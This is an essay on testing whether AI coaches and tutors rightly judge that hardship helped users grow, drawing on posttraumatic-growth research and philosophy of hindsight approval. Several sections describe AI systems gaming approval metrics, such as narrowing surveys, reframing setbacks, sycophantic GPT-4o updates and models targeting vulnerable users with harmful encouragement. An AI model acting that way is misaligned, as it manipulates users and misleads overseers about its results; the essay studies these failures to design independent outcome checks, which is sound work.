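# Independent outcome checks on AI systems that judge whether hardship served growth

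## What is being judged, and why the user's approval cannot settle it

Some AI systems coach people through a job search, tutor them or talk with them about their troubles. Part of that work is deciding how hard to make things. A tutor may hold back an answer so that the learner has to find it, and a counsellor may tell someone that a painful year taught them something. Such a system judges that hardship served growth. Hardship here means a person's effort, distress or loss that the system imposed, prolonged or interpreted. Growth means a lasting gain, measured against a baseline, in what the person can do, how they live or how they relate to others. An outcome check tests the judgment by measuring what happened to the person.

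Systems of this kind already exist. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes training software for people who answer American emergency calls. The software's designers set the difficulty to challenge trainees. When stakeholders reported frustration and falling motivation, the designers kept the difficulty but changed the feedback to credit what trainees did well and present struggle as productive learning. That description may well be accurate, but the same software now sets the hardship and explains its purpose to the trainee, and it would give the same explanation if the struggle had taught nothing.

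*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) compared three AI tutors. One answered on request, one withheld structure, and one adjusted its help to what the learner did. Eighteen learners named the tutor that answered on request as the most frustrating, and 40 named each of the other two. Frustration alone cannot show who learned more, and a developer who trained a tutor to minimize it would tend to produce one that hands over answers.

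### A coach that challenges the user

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, propose building such a system on purpose. They criticize how developers train language models. Raters compare replies and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar replies more common. This works for code and summaries, where a reader can judge success at once, but it works badly for relationships and hard decisions, where the reply people prefer may not be the one that helps them.

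They want providers to offer at least one mode, open to anyone who opts in, that serves long-term well-being. In this mode, the user picks a role for the model. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks along with the user, and a coach challenges the user. The coach must briefly explain why it pushes back, and the user can overrule it or change the mode. Prior consent means agreeing to a described hardship before it starts, with the option to withdraw that agreement. Opting in only partly meets this standard, because someone who picks "coach" from a menu may not yet know what the coach will put them through.

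Anderson and colleagues define well-being by a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, and hold that intense discomfort can add to it. Their examples are a woman in labour and an athlete straining toward a personal record. Both examples are persuasive partly because the result, a child or a heavier lift, can be observed apart from the person's feelings about the experience. A coach that tells an unemployed bookkeeper her thirty rejections built resilience has no such result to point to.

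The paper lists delayed outcomes that training could reward, such as reduced regret, progress toward goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. It suggests voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and then, where researchers have validated them, as training signals. The most resource-intensive version compares whole conversations and favours those that end in lower regret or greater clarity. An outsider could verify some of these outcomes, but regret and clarity are self-reported, and rewarding lower regret trains the system to get users to report less of it. Anderson and colleagues recognise part of this danger and ask for explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

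### The case for letting the person decide

The natural way to find out whether a hardship was worth it is to ask the person who went through it. Hindsight approval is that person's statement afterward that it was worth it, and a designer has good reasons to treat it as decisive.

Asking for the user's approval after the hardship avoids an obvious fault in asking during it. In the second week of a demanding course, many people would switch to an easier one, and a system that followed their wishes then would never recommend anything difficult. The person also knows things that no record holds, such as what the evenings were like or whether she can respect her new job. The question takes little effort to ask, and it suits people with quite different aims, which no single exam or income figure does.

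The most important reason is that if the person's verdict does not count, someone else's will, likely a company's. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) separates "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, similarly describes acceptable reliance on the model as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Anyone who overrides the user's verdict has to answer the charge of paternalism, whatever the measurements show.

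However, "on reflection" suggests a judge who is informed, unhurried and free of pressure, and a user tapping a phone at the end of a programme may be none of these. *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* argues more generally that anyone who bases well-being on a person's attitudes still has to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is hard to reconcile with giving that person ultimate authority.

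An AI system adds a difficulty of its own, because it helps to form the attitudes that it will later consult. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, set this out formally. Write τ for the whole course of events, including what the system did, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, time T. Their test of "reflective endorsement" is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures the person's dissatisfaction with τ as judged from θ_T, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D is high when the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The test has real merit, since it lets through actions that felt costly at the time and that the person later affirms. But in the same model the system's actions influence how preferences and beliefs change from one step to the next. So a system can keep D low by giving the person a better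 course of events, or by shifting θ_T until the actual course looks fine. It can also leave her believing that no easier route was open. Kanwal and Tran therefore do not let endorsement stand alone. They add a limit on how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as a human tutor, and a requirement that the system not worsen factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.

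A user's judgment that a hard year was worth it also doesn't show that the hardship was necessary. She is weighing the year she had against what came of it, and has no memory of how an easier year would have gone.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an AI coach runs a 12-week job-search and retraining programme for 1,000 people who have lost their jobs. A lottery assigns 500 people to the hard arm, where the coach applies its usual difficulty, with a heavy weekly load of applications, exercises without hints, and blunt practice interviews. The other 500 are in the light arm and face about half as much difficulty. In both arms, the coach decides when to help and when to hold back, and toward the end it tells each person which setbacks did them good. In week 12, it asks people whether the programme was worth it. The company uses the share who answer yes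 to train the next version of the coach.

Because chance alone decided which group each participant joined, the two groups should be much alike at the start. A difference between them a year later, such as in how many are working, would be evidence about the effect of the extra difficulty. A participant can't provide that evidence by judging her own twelve weeks.

### How approval can rise without growth

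The share of yes answers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Proxies are unavoidable and often work well. But Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people make the measure a target. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Paying by the line makes the line count a worse guide to useful work.

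How badly a proxy fails depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how hard training, selection or the system's own search pushes the measure upward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a simple way to picture it. Let a model draft N replies and keep the one with the highest score. With N at two the pressure is light; as N grows, the choice reaches further into the extreme scores, where the scoring rule's mistakes are more likely to be what put a reply on top. (The forms this failure takes, and the mathematics of each, are a subject of their own.)

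Suppose that 250 of the 500 people in the hard arm (50%) would at first say yes. The company tries variations in the coaching, records the answers, and trains the job coach to do more of whatever tended to come before a yes.

The coach might get better at its job. Fifty people who would have learned little now learn to interview well, find work and say yes. That makes 300 yeses out of 500, or 60%.

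The approval rate could also rise because fewer people are asked. Suppose 100 people quit before week 12, and only 10 of them would have answered yes. If the coach asks only the 400 who finished, it gets 240 yeses, which is again 60%, though nobody is better off. Harsher early weeks could raise the figure further by making more people with doubts quit.

Or the coach might change how people see what happened to them. Suppose it spends the last two weeks describing each rejection as a turning point, and 50 people who would have said no come to agree. Their skills and prospects have not changed, and the figure is 300 out of 500, or 60%.

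The number is the same in all these cases, so training on it cannot favour the first. It may well favour the others, since narrowing a survey is faster and easier than getting fifty more people into work. This can happen without any plan or ill will on the software's part.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the company's standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, then began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Because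 the update combined several changes, the company could say only that user feedback had likely amplified the problem.

The timing of a request for feedback can matter as much as who is asked. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports a small study in which predicted thumbs-up scores agreed closely with the developers' existing measure of quality. The developers still found the scores unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and to skip it after an early clarifying question, however useful.

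In controlled experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*) trained a small language model on approval from simulated users, some of them in therapy-like conversations. The model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement and rewarded it. When only 2% of users were open to this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and behaved properly with the rest. The harm to those few users would hardly show in an average over all users.

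In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is trained on feedback from users and cannot see which of them want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation-seekers among simulated users, then tested each trained model on 1,000 online posts about personal conflicts in which a community had already decided who was at fault. For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared at-fault posters three to four points more often. Asking for candour gave no measurable protection. Endorsement rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request. Training without validation-seekers did not shift the model's judgments, so the damage came from what users rewarded, not from training on feedback itself.

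These experiments used approval given during or just after a conversation. A plain falsehood should be less likely to win approval weeks later, because by then the user knows whether she has a job. It is much less clear that delay protects against a flattering interpretation of the hardship, and a coach with twelve weeks of access has had far more time to offer one.

### Three questions for every check

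Hindsight approval is still useful. A participant who says the programme wasted three months is telling the company something it should hear, and OpenAI likewise notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But approval cannot show that the system that gathered it judged well. The same questions apply to any other evidence offered in its place.

1. Can the system move the reading without producing growth?
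2. Who is missing from the data?
3. Does the system earn reward from the result?

In the job programme, user approval is a poor measure because the coach can talk the figure up, people who quit are not counted, and the company trains on it. A functional outcome is a result in daily life, such as being in work, passing an unaided test or keeping up relationships. If the company checks employment in payroll records a year later, the coach cannot talk that result up. The records will miss people who moved abroad or work informally, so somebody has to find out how many there are. Other evidence needs an independent assessor to judge the outcome, someone who is neither the user nor the system and is not paid according to the result.

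Reward is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can change while the measurement stays the same. A held-out check is one whose results nobody uses to train, tune or select the system. Payroll records can serve as a held-out check as long as the company doesn't use them for any of these purposes. If it starts training the coach on them, the coach may learn to steer people into the first available job, and being on a payroll will then be weaker evidence of growth.

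## Turning "it made me grow" into a claim that can be tested

Suppose the bookkeeper with the thirty rejections is in the hard arm of the job programme, and call her Ruth. In week 12 the coach tells her that the rejections made her grow, and she agrees. To check that sentence, somebody first has to say what would make it false. It contains three claims:

1. Ruth changed for the better, and the change lasted.
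2. The hardship caused the change.
3. Less hardship would not have done as well.

Ruth could be right about the first claim and wrong about the others. She might interview better a year later because the coach gave her good advice about her CV, or because a year had gone by. Or she may have learned from the rejections, but would have learned as much from ten as from thirty. The third claim matters because the coach, unlike an earthquake, can be made gentler, so there needs to be a reason for the amount of hardship it chooses.

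The first claim needs a baseline, which is a measurement taken before the hardship starts, and the same measurement again later. The second needs a comparison group of similar people who got the same advice without the imposed difficulty. The third needs people who went through a lower dose, such as the light arm. Written out in full for Ruth, the claim might run:

> Before the programme, Ruth scored 4 out of 10 in an unaided practice interview. A year after it, she scores 6. She would have scored less than 6 if she had received the same advice with no imposed difficulty, and also if she had faced half the difficulty.

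That is duller than "the rejections made you stronger", but it can turn out wrong in several places.

A little notation shows how the parts fit together. Let B be the baseline score and Y(d) the score a year later after a dose d of difficulty, where 1 is the coach's usual dose, ½ is the light arm's and 0 is none. Then

Y(1) − B = [Y(0) − B] + [Y(½) − Y(0)] + [Y(1) − Y(½)]

The left side is the total improvement, which is all that Ruth can notice. On the right, the first bracket is the improvement that would have happened anyway, the second is what the lighter dose adds, and the third is what the extra difficulty adds. In an invented example, people start at an average of 4.0, and a year later they average 5.5 with no imposed difficulty, 5.9 in the light arm and 6.0 in the hard arm. The hard arm has improved by 2.0 points, made up of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Participants who say they improved are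 right, but the extra difficulty added only 0.1 points.

The company's lottery has no group without imposed difficulty, so it can estimate the last bracket but not the one before it. If the hard and light arms have the same outcomes, the third claim fails but the second remains open, because the lighter dose may have been enough to produce all the growth.

Even with a lottery, nobody can observe more than one of Ruth's three possible scores, because she went through only one version of the programme. Comparing groups gives only averages, which may allow the coach to tell her that people who started where she did gained more on average in the hard arm, but cannot establish that the extra difficulty helped her.

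### What people report after adversity

Psychologists have argued for thirty years over the claim "it made me grow," mostly about hardships much worse than a job search. Posttraumatic growth is their term for positive change that people report after adversity such as bereavement, serious illness or war. Nobody chose these hardships or controlled how much of them people faced, so the findings do not apply directly to a coaching programme. The method of measurement does apply, because most of the research relies on asking people afterward how much they grew.

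The usual instrument is the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory (Tedeschi and Calhoun, 1996). It has 21 statements, such as "I have more compassion for others", in five areas: new possibilities, relations with others, personal strength, spiritual change and appreciation of life. Respondents rate how far each change is true of them as a result of the crisis. High scores are common. Jayawickreme (2022), in *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?*, reports that 58 to 83% of survivors report positive change in at least some part of their lives.

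To answer each of those statements, the respondent has to judge how she is now, recall how she was before, compare the two, estimate the size of the difference, and decide how much of it the event caused. The first four steps cover the first claim about Ruth, and the fifth covers the second. None covers the third, because the inventory has no question about whether a lesser event would have been enough.

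People do not seem to do this work. *Can Respondents Accurately Self-Report Posttraumatic Growth* (2023) timed 310 students on one of two growth questionnaires and on a simpler version that asked only how they were at present. The full questions should have taken much longer, but one questionnaire took only very slightly longer than its simpler version, and the other showed no difference. A second experiment, with 306 students, coached some of them through the steps. The coached students reported less growth, but their scores still bore little relation to the measures that a valid growth score should match.

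### Reported growth and measured change

To check whether reports of growth are accurate, researchers need a measurement from before the trauma, but they can't predict who will experience one. In *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?*, Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009) therefore surveyed 1,528 students at four American universities, then surveyed 1,281 of them again eight weeks later. Between the surveys, 122 had experienced an event that caused them considerable to extreme distress, most often the sudden death of someone close or a loved one's life-threatening illness, accident or assault.

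Both times, the students rated themselves on five standard scales and on the inventory's statements, reworded to describe the present. Measured change is the second rating minus the first. After the event, the students also filled in the ordinary inventory, which gives their reported growth.

Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019) repeated the design over one semester with 64 students who experienced a trauma during that time, in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*. The table shows how reported growth correlated with each measured change in the two studies. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation, and an asterisk marks those the researchers found statistically significant.

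| Measured change in | 122 students (2009) | 64 students (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory's own statements | 0.22* | −0.22 |
| Positive relationships | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Meaning in life | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Gratitude | 0.03 | −0.14 |
| Religious commitment | 0.29* | 0.08 |
| Distress | 0.26* | 0.43* |

In the earlier study, reported growth was almost unrelated to measured change, except in religious commitment. Even on identical statements, the correlation was 0.22, which means the two shared about 5% of their variation. The later study did not find even that much. In both studies, students who reported more growth had become more distressed.

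The measured changes were not just noise, although subtracting one questionnaire score from another gives a noisy number, which can hide a real relation. In the figures that Frazier's team gave in the Canadian Psychological Association's *Trauma Section Newsletter*, students whose relationships improved also became less distressed, with a correlation of −0.43. In the same figures, reported growth correlated at 0.52 with positive reinterpretation, the habit of looking for a good side to what happened. An AI coach could easily teach that habit, and reported growth might well rise as a result. Boals and colleagues did not find a link between positive reinterpretation and reported growth (0.01), but they had asked about students' general habits at the start of term, not about how they coped with the event.

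At the end of the semester, Boals and colleagues also asked students to rate how they had been at its start, with no mention of any trauma, and subtracted that from how they were now. This recalled change agreed fairly well with measured change, at 0.67, though part of the agreement is built in because both figures use the same end-of-term rating. Reported growth tracked neither. People had some idea of whether their lives had got better or worse, but their answers stopped reflecting it when they were asked to credit an event with making them grow. On average, the 64 students had declined by about 5 points, from 96 to 91, yet their reported growth averaged 38 on an inventory that cannot record a loss.

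Both studies are short and rely on students. *Changing for Better or Worse?* (2015) followed soldiers for longer, testing 479 Dutch soldiers before they went to Iraq, 382 of them five months after their return, and 331 at fifteen months. Soldiers who reported more growth at five months had more symptoms of posttraumatic stress at fifteen, even after controlling for the severity of deployment, stress at five months, and personality and cognitive ability before departure.

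The evidence does not establish that believing in one's growth does harm. Boals and colleagues describe how the same pattern could arise if the belief helped. The people who suffer most need comfort most, so they might persuade themselves that they grew, which would ease some of their distress but still leave them worse off than people who suffered less. Only an experiment could determine whether the belief helps or harms. A company that wants to check its coach can conclude only that a high growth score does not show that someone is doing well.

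### Growth, recovery and the passing of time

A baseline measurement can test the first claim. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) offers the broadest evidence on the second. It pooled 122 longitudinal studies, with 154 separate samples and 98,436 people, and excluded any that relied on asking people afterward how much they had changed. In the studies that measured people before the event, self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery tended to improve, but meaning in life and spirituality did not.

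So some people do change for the better after bad events. But Mangelsdorf and colleagues found the same upward trend after good events, with no general sign that bad ones had the stronger effect. And in most of the studies with a control group, people who had gone through the event did not differ significantly from those who had not. The improvement could have come from time, ordinary maturing or something else in their lives. The gain that would have come anyway is the first bracket in the sum above, and in these studies it may be most of the total.

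The findings don't rule out that adversity can produce growth, because a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real and few of the studies had control groups. They are stronger evidence against the claim that growth requires suffering. If a good event can produce as much growth as a bad one, a coach that made somebody miserable cannot justify it by the person's improvement alone.

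*Assessing the Validity of Self-Reported Stress-Related Growth* (Frazier and Kaler, 2006) made a similar comparison without a baseline. It matched each of 70 people from a US national survey who had had breast cancer with someone of the same age, sex, education, ethnicity and marital status. The only clear difference between the groups was that spirituality was more important to those who had been ill. A second study found about the same level of well-being in 34 students who said that something good had come of the worst thing in their lives and 34 who had been through the same kinds of event but saw nothing good in them.

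Mangelsdorf and colleagues also separate growth from recovery, a distinction the job programme needs. In their example, a father loses his only child and withdraws from his partner and friends. He has recovered if he later restores those relationships to what they were, and has grown only if they end up better than before. Ruth enrolled shortly after losing her job, probably at a low point, so a baseline from that week would make any return to normal look like growth. The company could ask for older evidence, such as her employment history, but the light arm is the better safeguard because its members started from the same low point and would recover too.

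### Why memory misleads without any manipulation

Even without flattery from a coach, people can feel they have improved by remembering themselves as worse than they were. According to Frazier and Kaler's summary, McFarland and Alvaro (2000) found across four studies that people who said a stressful event had changed them had disparaged their past selves rather than actually grown.

An older experiment shows the same thing after a hardship much closer to coaching. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Everyone rated their own study skills at the start and tried to recall that rating after the course ended. Students who had taken the course recalled a lower rating than they had given, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course takers also reported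 more improvement and expected better grades, but their grades did not improve.

The students had put in effort and believed that such courses work, so when they had little present evidence of improvement, they remembered their starting point as lower than it was. Suppose Ruth scored 4 in her first practice interview and scores 4 again in week 12. If she now remembers the first score as a 3, she will sincerely report a gain. People in the hard arm have put in more effort than people in the light arm, so they may have more reason to misremember their starting point in this way. A lottery does not correct for that, because the lottery itself created the difference in effort. The company has to record the baseline at the start and keep it, because it cannot reconstruct one in week 12.

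People are poor at remembering how much they have changed, even when nothing dramatic has happened. Jayawickreme cites a study that measured the personality of 290 students six times over four years and then asked them how much they had changed. Their answers correlated with the measured changes at about 0.2. Culture may also influence reports of growth after hardship. The idea that suffering improves people is common in religion and literature, and some respondents may simply be reporting what they think is supposed to happen.

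### The defence of self-reported growth

Calhoun and Tedeschi, who built the inventory, answer much of this in *The Foundations of Posttraumatic Growth* (2004). They accept that people disparage their past selves and that all self-reports contain error, but deny that this explains the reports away. Inventory scores show no relation to a standard test of whether people answer to look good. Survivors describe losses along with gains, which people whitewashing the event would be unlikely to do. In the two psychologists' clinical experience, bereaved parents are often too distressed to manage how others see them. Other people have also confirmed some reports, although *Investigating the Veracity of Self-Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* (2015) found that friends and relatives confirmed only the negative changes.

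Blackie and Jayawickreme (2014), in *Promoting Change in Posttraumatic Growth Research*, reply that most of this shows survivors sincerely believe they have grown but doesn't settle whether they have. That seems right, and it applies equally to the students in the study-skills course, who were also sincere.

In *Posttraumatic Growth: Some Needed Corrections and Reminders* (2014), Tedeschi and three colleagues argued that the critics rely heavily on one problematic study, and that the evidence for the inventory is stronger than the evidence against it. The first point is weaker now, because Boals and colleagues list five other studies in which reported growth did not match measured change, along with one important exception. A stronger objection to the critics is that Tedeschi and Calhoun's theory concerns events that shake a person's basic beliefs. Growth after such events may take months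 or years, so following students for a few weeks is a weak test of the theory. Gendre, Soubelet and Callahan (2025), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, still describe the nature of reported growth as debated.

Calhoun and Tedeschi also argue that a belief in growth may have effects whether or not it is accurate. They discuss a surfer who was lost at sea for 18 hours and declared soon after his rescue that he had learned to value people. He may later put this down to relief, or he may go home and work on his marriage. If his wife responds, the belief will have helped to make itself true. They also cite a large study of people with HIV in which reported growth tended to come before improvements in health-related behaviour. This is a good reason to take Ruth's belief seriously and to look at what she does next, since her behaviour, unlike her week-12 answer, will show which version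 of the surfer's story fits her.

Boerner, Joseph and Murphy take a middle position in *A Theory on Reports of Constructive (real) and Illusory Posttraumatic Growth*. They suggest that reports of growth are more likely to be real when the person can bear the distress and take in what happened, and more likely to be illusory when she has to shut out the distress. Their example is someone who was raised to take pride in being strong, among people with no patience for negative feelings, and who turns her sadness into talk of what she gained. The theory is untested in this form, but an AI coach that praises resilience every day and ignores regret would create a similar environment.

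### Who decides what counts as growth

Jayawickreme and Blackie (2014), in *Posttraumatic Growth as Positive Personality Change*, find no agreed definition of growth and describe four competing ones. Tedeschi and Calhoun look for positive change in their five areas. Joseph and Linley equate growth with a rise in psychological well-being, which includes purpose and autonomy and does not require feeling happier. Pals and McAdams see growth as revising one's life story, often so that a bad chapter leads to a good one. Hobfoll and colleagues count a newly found benefit as growth only once the person has begun to act on it.

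If growth means a better life story, an AI coach that is good with words can supply the story, and little that happens to Ruth afterward could count against it. A definition based on action is much harder to satisfy by talking. Blackie and Jayawickreme describe a woman who realizes after a trauma that her family should come first. If she then returns to her old hours because of work pressure, they doubt that she grew.

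Defining growth as a lasting, measured gain favors changes that show in action. As Calhoun and Tedeschi point out, a person may come to appreciate life more deeply in a way that no observer could detect, and a test of this kind will miss that change. When Ruth fails the test, the coach's claim lacks support, but something valuable may still have happened to her.

Good outcomes can also occur without growth. Calhoun and Tedeschi mention a widow who receives a large insurance payment, which is welcome but isn't growth. Similarly, Ruth might have a job because a cousin offered her one. Having a job is, on its own, only weak evidence that any single participant gained something, but luck of that kind should even out between two arms of 500 participants.

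Ruth may interview better but have dropped her friends to keep up with the applications. In *Posttraumatic Growth and Depreciation as Independent Experiences and Predictors of Well-Being*, Cann, Calhoun and colleagues (2010) asked people about positive and negative changes and found that reported gains and reported losses were uncorrelated. A list of gains therefore doesn't show what the person lost. Blackie and Jayawickreme hesitate to say how many gains, or how large, would outweigh a decline elsewhere, and nobody seems to have a good general answer. A company can at least measure the losses and publish them next to the gains.

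Blackie and Jayawickreme answer "all of the above" to the question of whether the survivor or the researcher should decide. Survivors say what mattered, and researchers work out whether it is new or something they already know how to measure. For the job programme, this suggests that Ruth should say what she is aiming for and somebody other than the coach should determine whether she achieved it.

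### Goals named in advance and a fixed list

The company could measure everyone on a fixed list of outcomes or ask each participant to name her goals before she starts. With a fixed list, the company can combine results from a thousand people, and a coach cannot change the list halfway through. But any list reflects the priorities of the people who wrote it. If the list covers pay and hours, and a participant wants to be home when her son gets back from school, the company may count her as a failure for working fewer hours to meet that goal.

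Goals that the user names fit her better and partly answer the charge of paternalism, but they are also easier to tamper with. A coach that helps people choose their goals can guide them toward modest ones, which would make it look good a year later. Someone else should therefore collect the goals before the first session, with a date and a level for each so that it is possible to miss them. "Become more confident" is too vague, but "work at least 20 hours a week by next June, finishing by three o'clock" is specific enough.

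The lottery solves most of the problem of comparing a thousand different goals, some much harder than others. If participants write down their goals before anyone learns which arm they are in, hard and easy goals should be spread about equally over the two arms, and the company can compare the share of people who reached theirs.

The two methods can be combined by using a short list for everyone and adding one or two of each person's own goals, which takes little more effort than either method alone. Calhoun and Tedeschi recommend something similar for research. They suggest following the inventory with an open question about anything positive it left out, though they add that some researchers learned almost nothing more from it. People recovering from trauma may have more in common than people choosing a career.

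### When the person's values change

Suppose Ruth wrote in January that she wanted a salaried post in accounts. By December she is doing a few hours of freelance work and says she has stopped caring about salaries and now values her freedom. An interviewer couldn't tell from her answers whether she has learned what she really wants, is making peace with a disappointment, or is repeating something the coach told her many times.

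A change of goals does not by itself show growth or manipulation. Blackie and Jayawickreme cite research on people coping with a serious loss in which 40% reported no change in their life goals, and keeping one's goals was associated with recovery. But people are also entitled to learn from a hard year, and a check that held them to what they wanted at the start of it would penalize the participants who had learned the most.

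A workable rule is to keep the old goal and add the new one. The company scores the January goal as Ruth wrote it, and records the new goal with its own date and a result that would count as failure. For the new goal, it counts only what happens after that date, so nobody can adopt a goal that has already been met. If Ruth values her freedom, she might turn down a full-time offer in the spring or build up her list of clients. If she takes the first salaried post that comes along, she did not hold the new value very strongly.

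The company should also compare how often people in the two arms change their goals, and in which direction. Applying Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences requires such a comparison. If 30% of the hard arm and 10% of the light arm give up on salaried work, the extra difficulty changed what people wanted, and somebody should read the conversations to find out how.

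The January score tests the coach, which told Ruth in week 12 that the rejections had done her good. She does not have to accept the score as a verdict on her year. She may be glad that she missed the goal, and she is free to say so.

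## Asking for consent before the hardship instead of approval after it

Suppose Ruth is glad that the coach was hard on her, and nobody talked her into feeling that way. The year taught her to live on less and to enjoy working alone, and she would not go back. The coach may still have been wrong to be hard on her, even if her gladness is sincere and reasonable.

### Being glad of a bad choice

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) starts with a common way of thinking. One evening she is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. This reasoning seems to rest on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, you should want something now if you can expect that you will reasonably be glad of it later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a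 judge than you are today.

Harman's counterexample is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she will love her child and be glad she had it. That gladness will be reasonable and will not depend on any false belief, but she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does. Harman argues that loving a particular child changes what it is reasonable for a mother to prefer. The girl has no child to love yet, so she does not have the mother's reason.

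If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman thinks she can still choose wrongly, since one of the two paths is much worse. Asking which choice would leave a person more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines a woman who is barely coping with four children. If she has a fifth, the whole family will be worse off, but she will cherish the child fiercely, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. A coach that replaced its yes-or-no question with a ten-point scale could therefore still favor the worse choice.

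People also become attached to their own characters, and Harman's example of this is closer to coaching. Someone who is happy being a bit lazy and challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves. She expects the Reserves to make her tough and respectful, and to make her value those traits. Her later approval would come from the character the Army had given her, so it is a poor reason to enlist.

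Harman concedes that the reasoning is usually good, since we are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one, as with the paper. Expected gladness stops being good evidence that a choice is better when the gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, when it would come from love for someone, or when the person could no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. A job-search course seldom changes anyone that much, so Ruth's gladness may be fair evidence if the coach has been honest with her. Her gladness would be much weaker evidence after a year of AI counselling meant to change how she sees herself.

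### Being glad of what somebody else chose for you

In all these examples people choose for themselves, whereas the coach decides how hard to make things for Ruth. Dana Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines decisions made for other people, mostly by parents for their children. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had defended parental power as a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. Howard tests this idea on a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini circus family. When the clown was a boy, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and in old age the clown blessed him for it. The father was wrong to do this, even though he could have predicted his son's gratitude.

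The father wrongly considers only one future, since the son would also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone. He also overlooks that the injury ruled out most other lives. The son may value clowning for itself, or he may have adapted to the only life left to him, and we can't tell which from his gladness. Ruth could be in a milder version of the son's position if she has used up her savings by week 12 and would find it hard to accept that the programme was a mistake.

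Howard thinks later attitudes can count even when the treatment produced them. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs and then points to the patient's approval. Rawls thought the approval irrelevant. Howard thinks he dismissed it too quickly, since all our values have causes, and piano lessons also create the taste for music that makes a child grateful for them later. In her view, later gladness supports a choice if the person will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. If the person would be glad either way, the decision needs other grounds.

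Harman discusses a similar rule and leaves open whether it always holds. Howard is stricter than Harman about gladness and does not accept it alone as a reason, even in ordinary cases. Her view suits an AI coach better because the coach has so much influence over how its users come to feel.

The job programme can make Howard's comparison because it has people in both a hard arm and a light arm. Suppose 60% of the hard arm are glad of the difficulty they had, but only 10% of the light arm wish they had faced more. By Howard's rule, those answers don't support the extra difficulty. Comparing the arms addresses a better question, but the answers still aren't independent evidence because the same coach talked to both arms for twelve weeks.

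Howard's parents have to guess what their children will think, because a small child can't give consent. Ruth is an adult, so the coach can ask her first and has no excuse for guessing.

### The "thank you" theory in psychiatry

Hospitals sometimes admit psychiatric patients against their will, and psychiatrists have long defended this by predicting that the patients will come to agree. Alan Stone called this defense the "thank you" theory. Involuntary admission comes closest to a real test of hindsight approval as a justification, because researchers can ask patients whether they agree with the admission when it happens and again later.

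For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the patients they reached again, 64 had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital. At the second interview, 33 of those 64 (52%) said they had needed it after all. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally agreed that they needed hospital changed their minds.

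About half the objectors changed their view, but they did not become grateful. Among the patients interviewed twice, reports of how far others had coerced them and feelings about having been admitted stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that a better mood had simply made patients more positive about everything. Coercion seems to have made objectors less likely to change their view, although the groups were small. Of those who felt coerced, 20 of 45 (44%) changed their view, compared with 13 of 18 (72%) of those who did not feel coerced.

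Gardner and colleagues interpret this using an argument by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. If enough patients later approve, that may show doctors were right not to give too much weight to their refusals. But later approval does not turn a refusal into consent, and the patients were still coerced.

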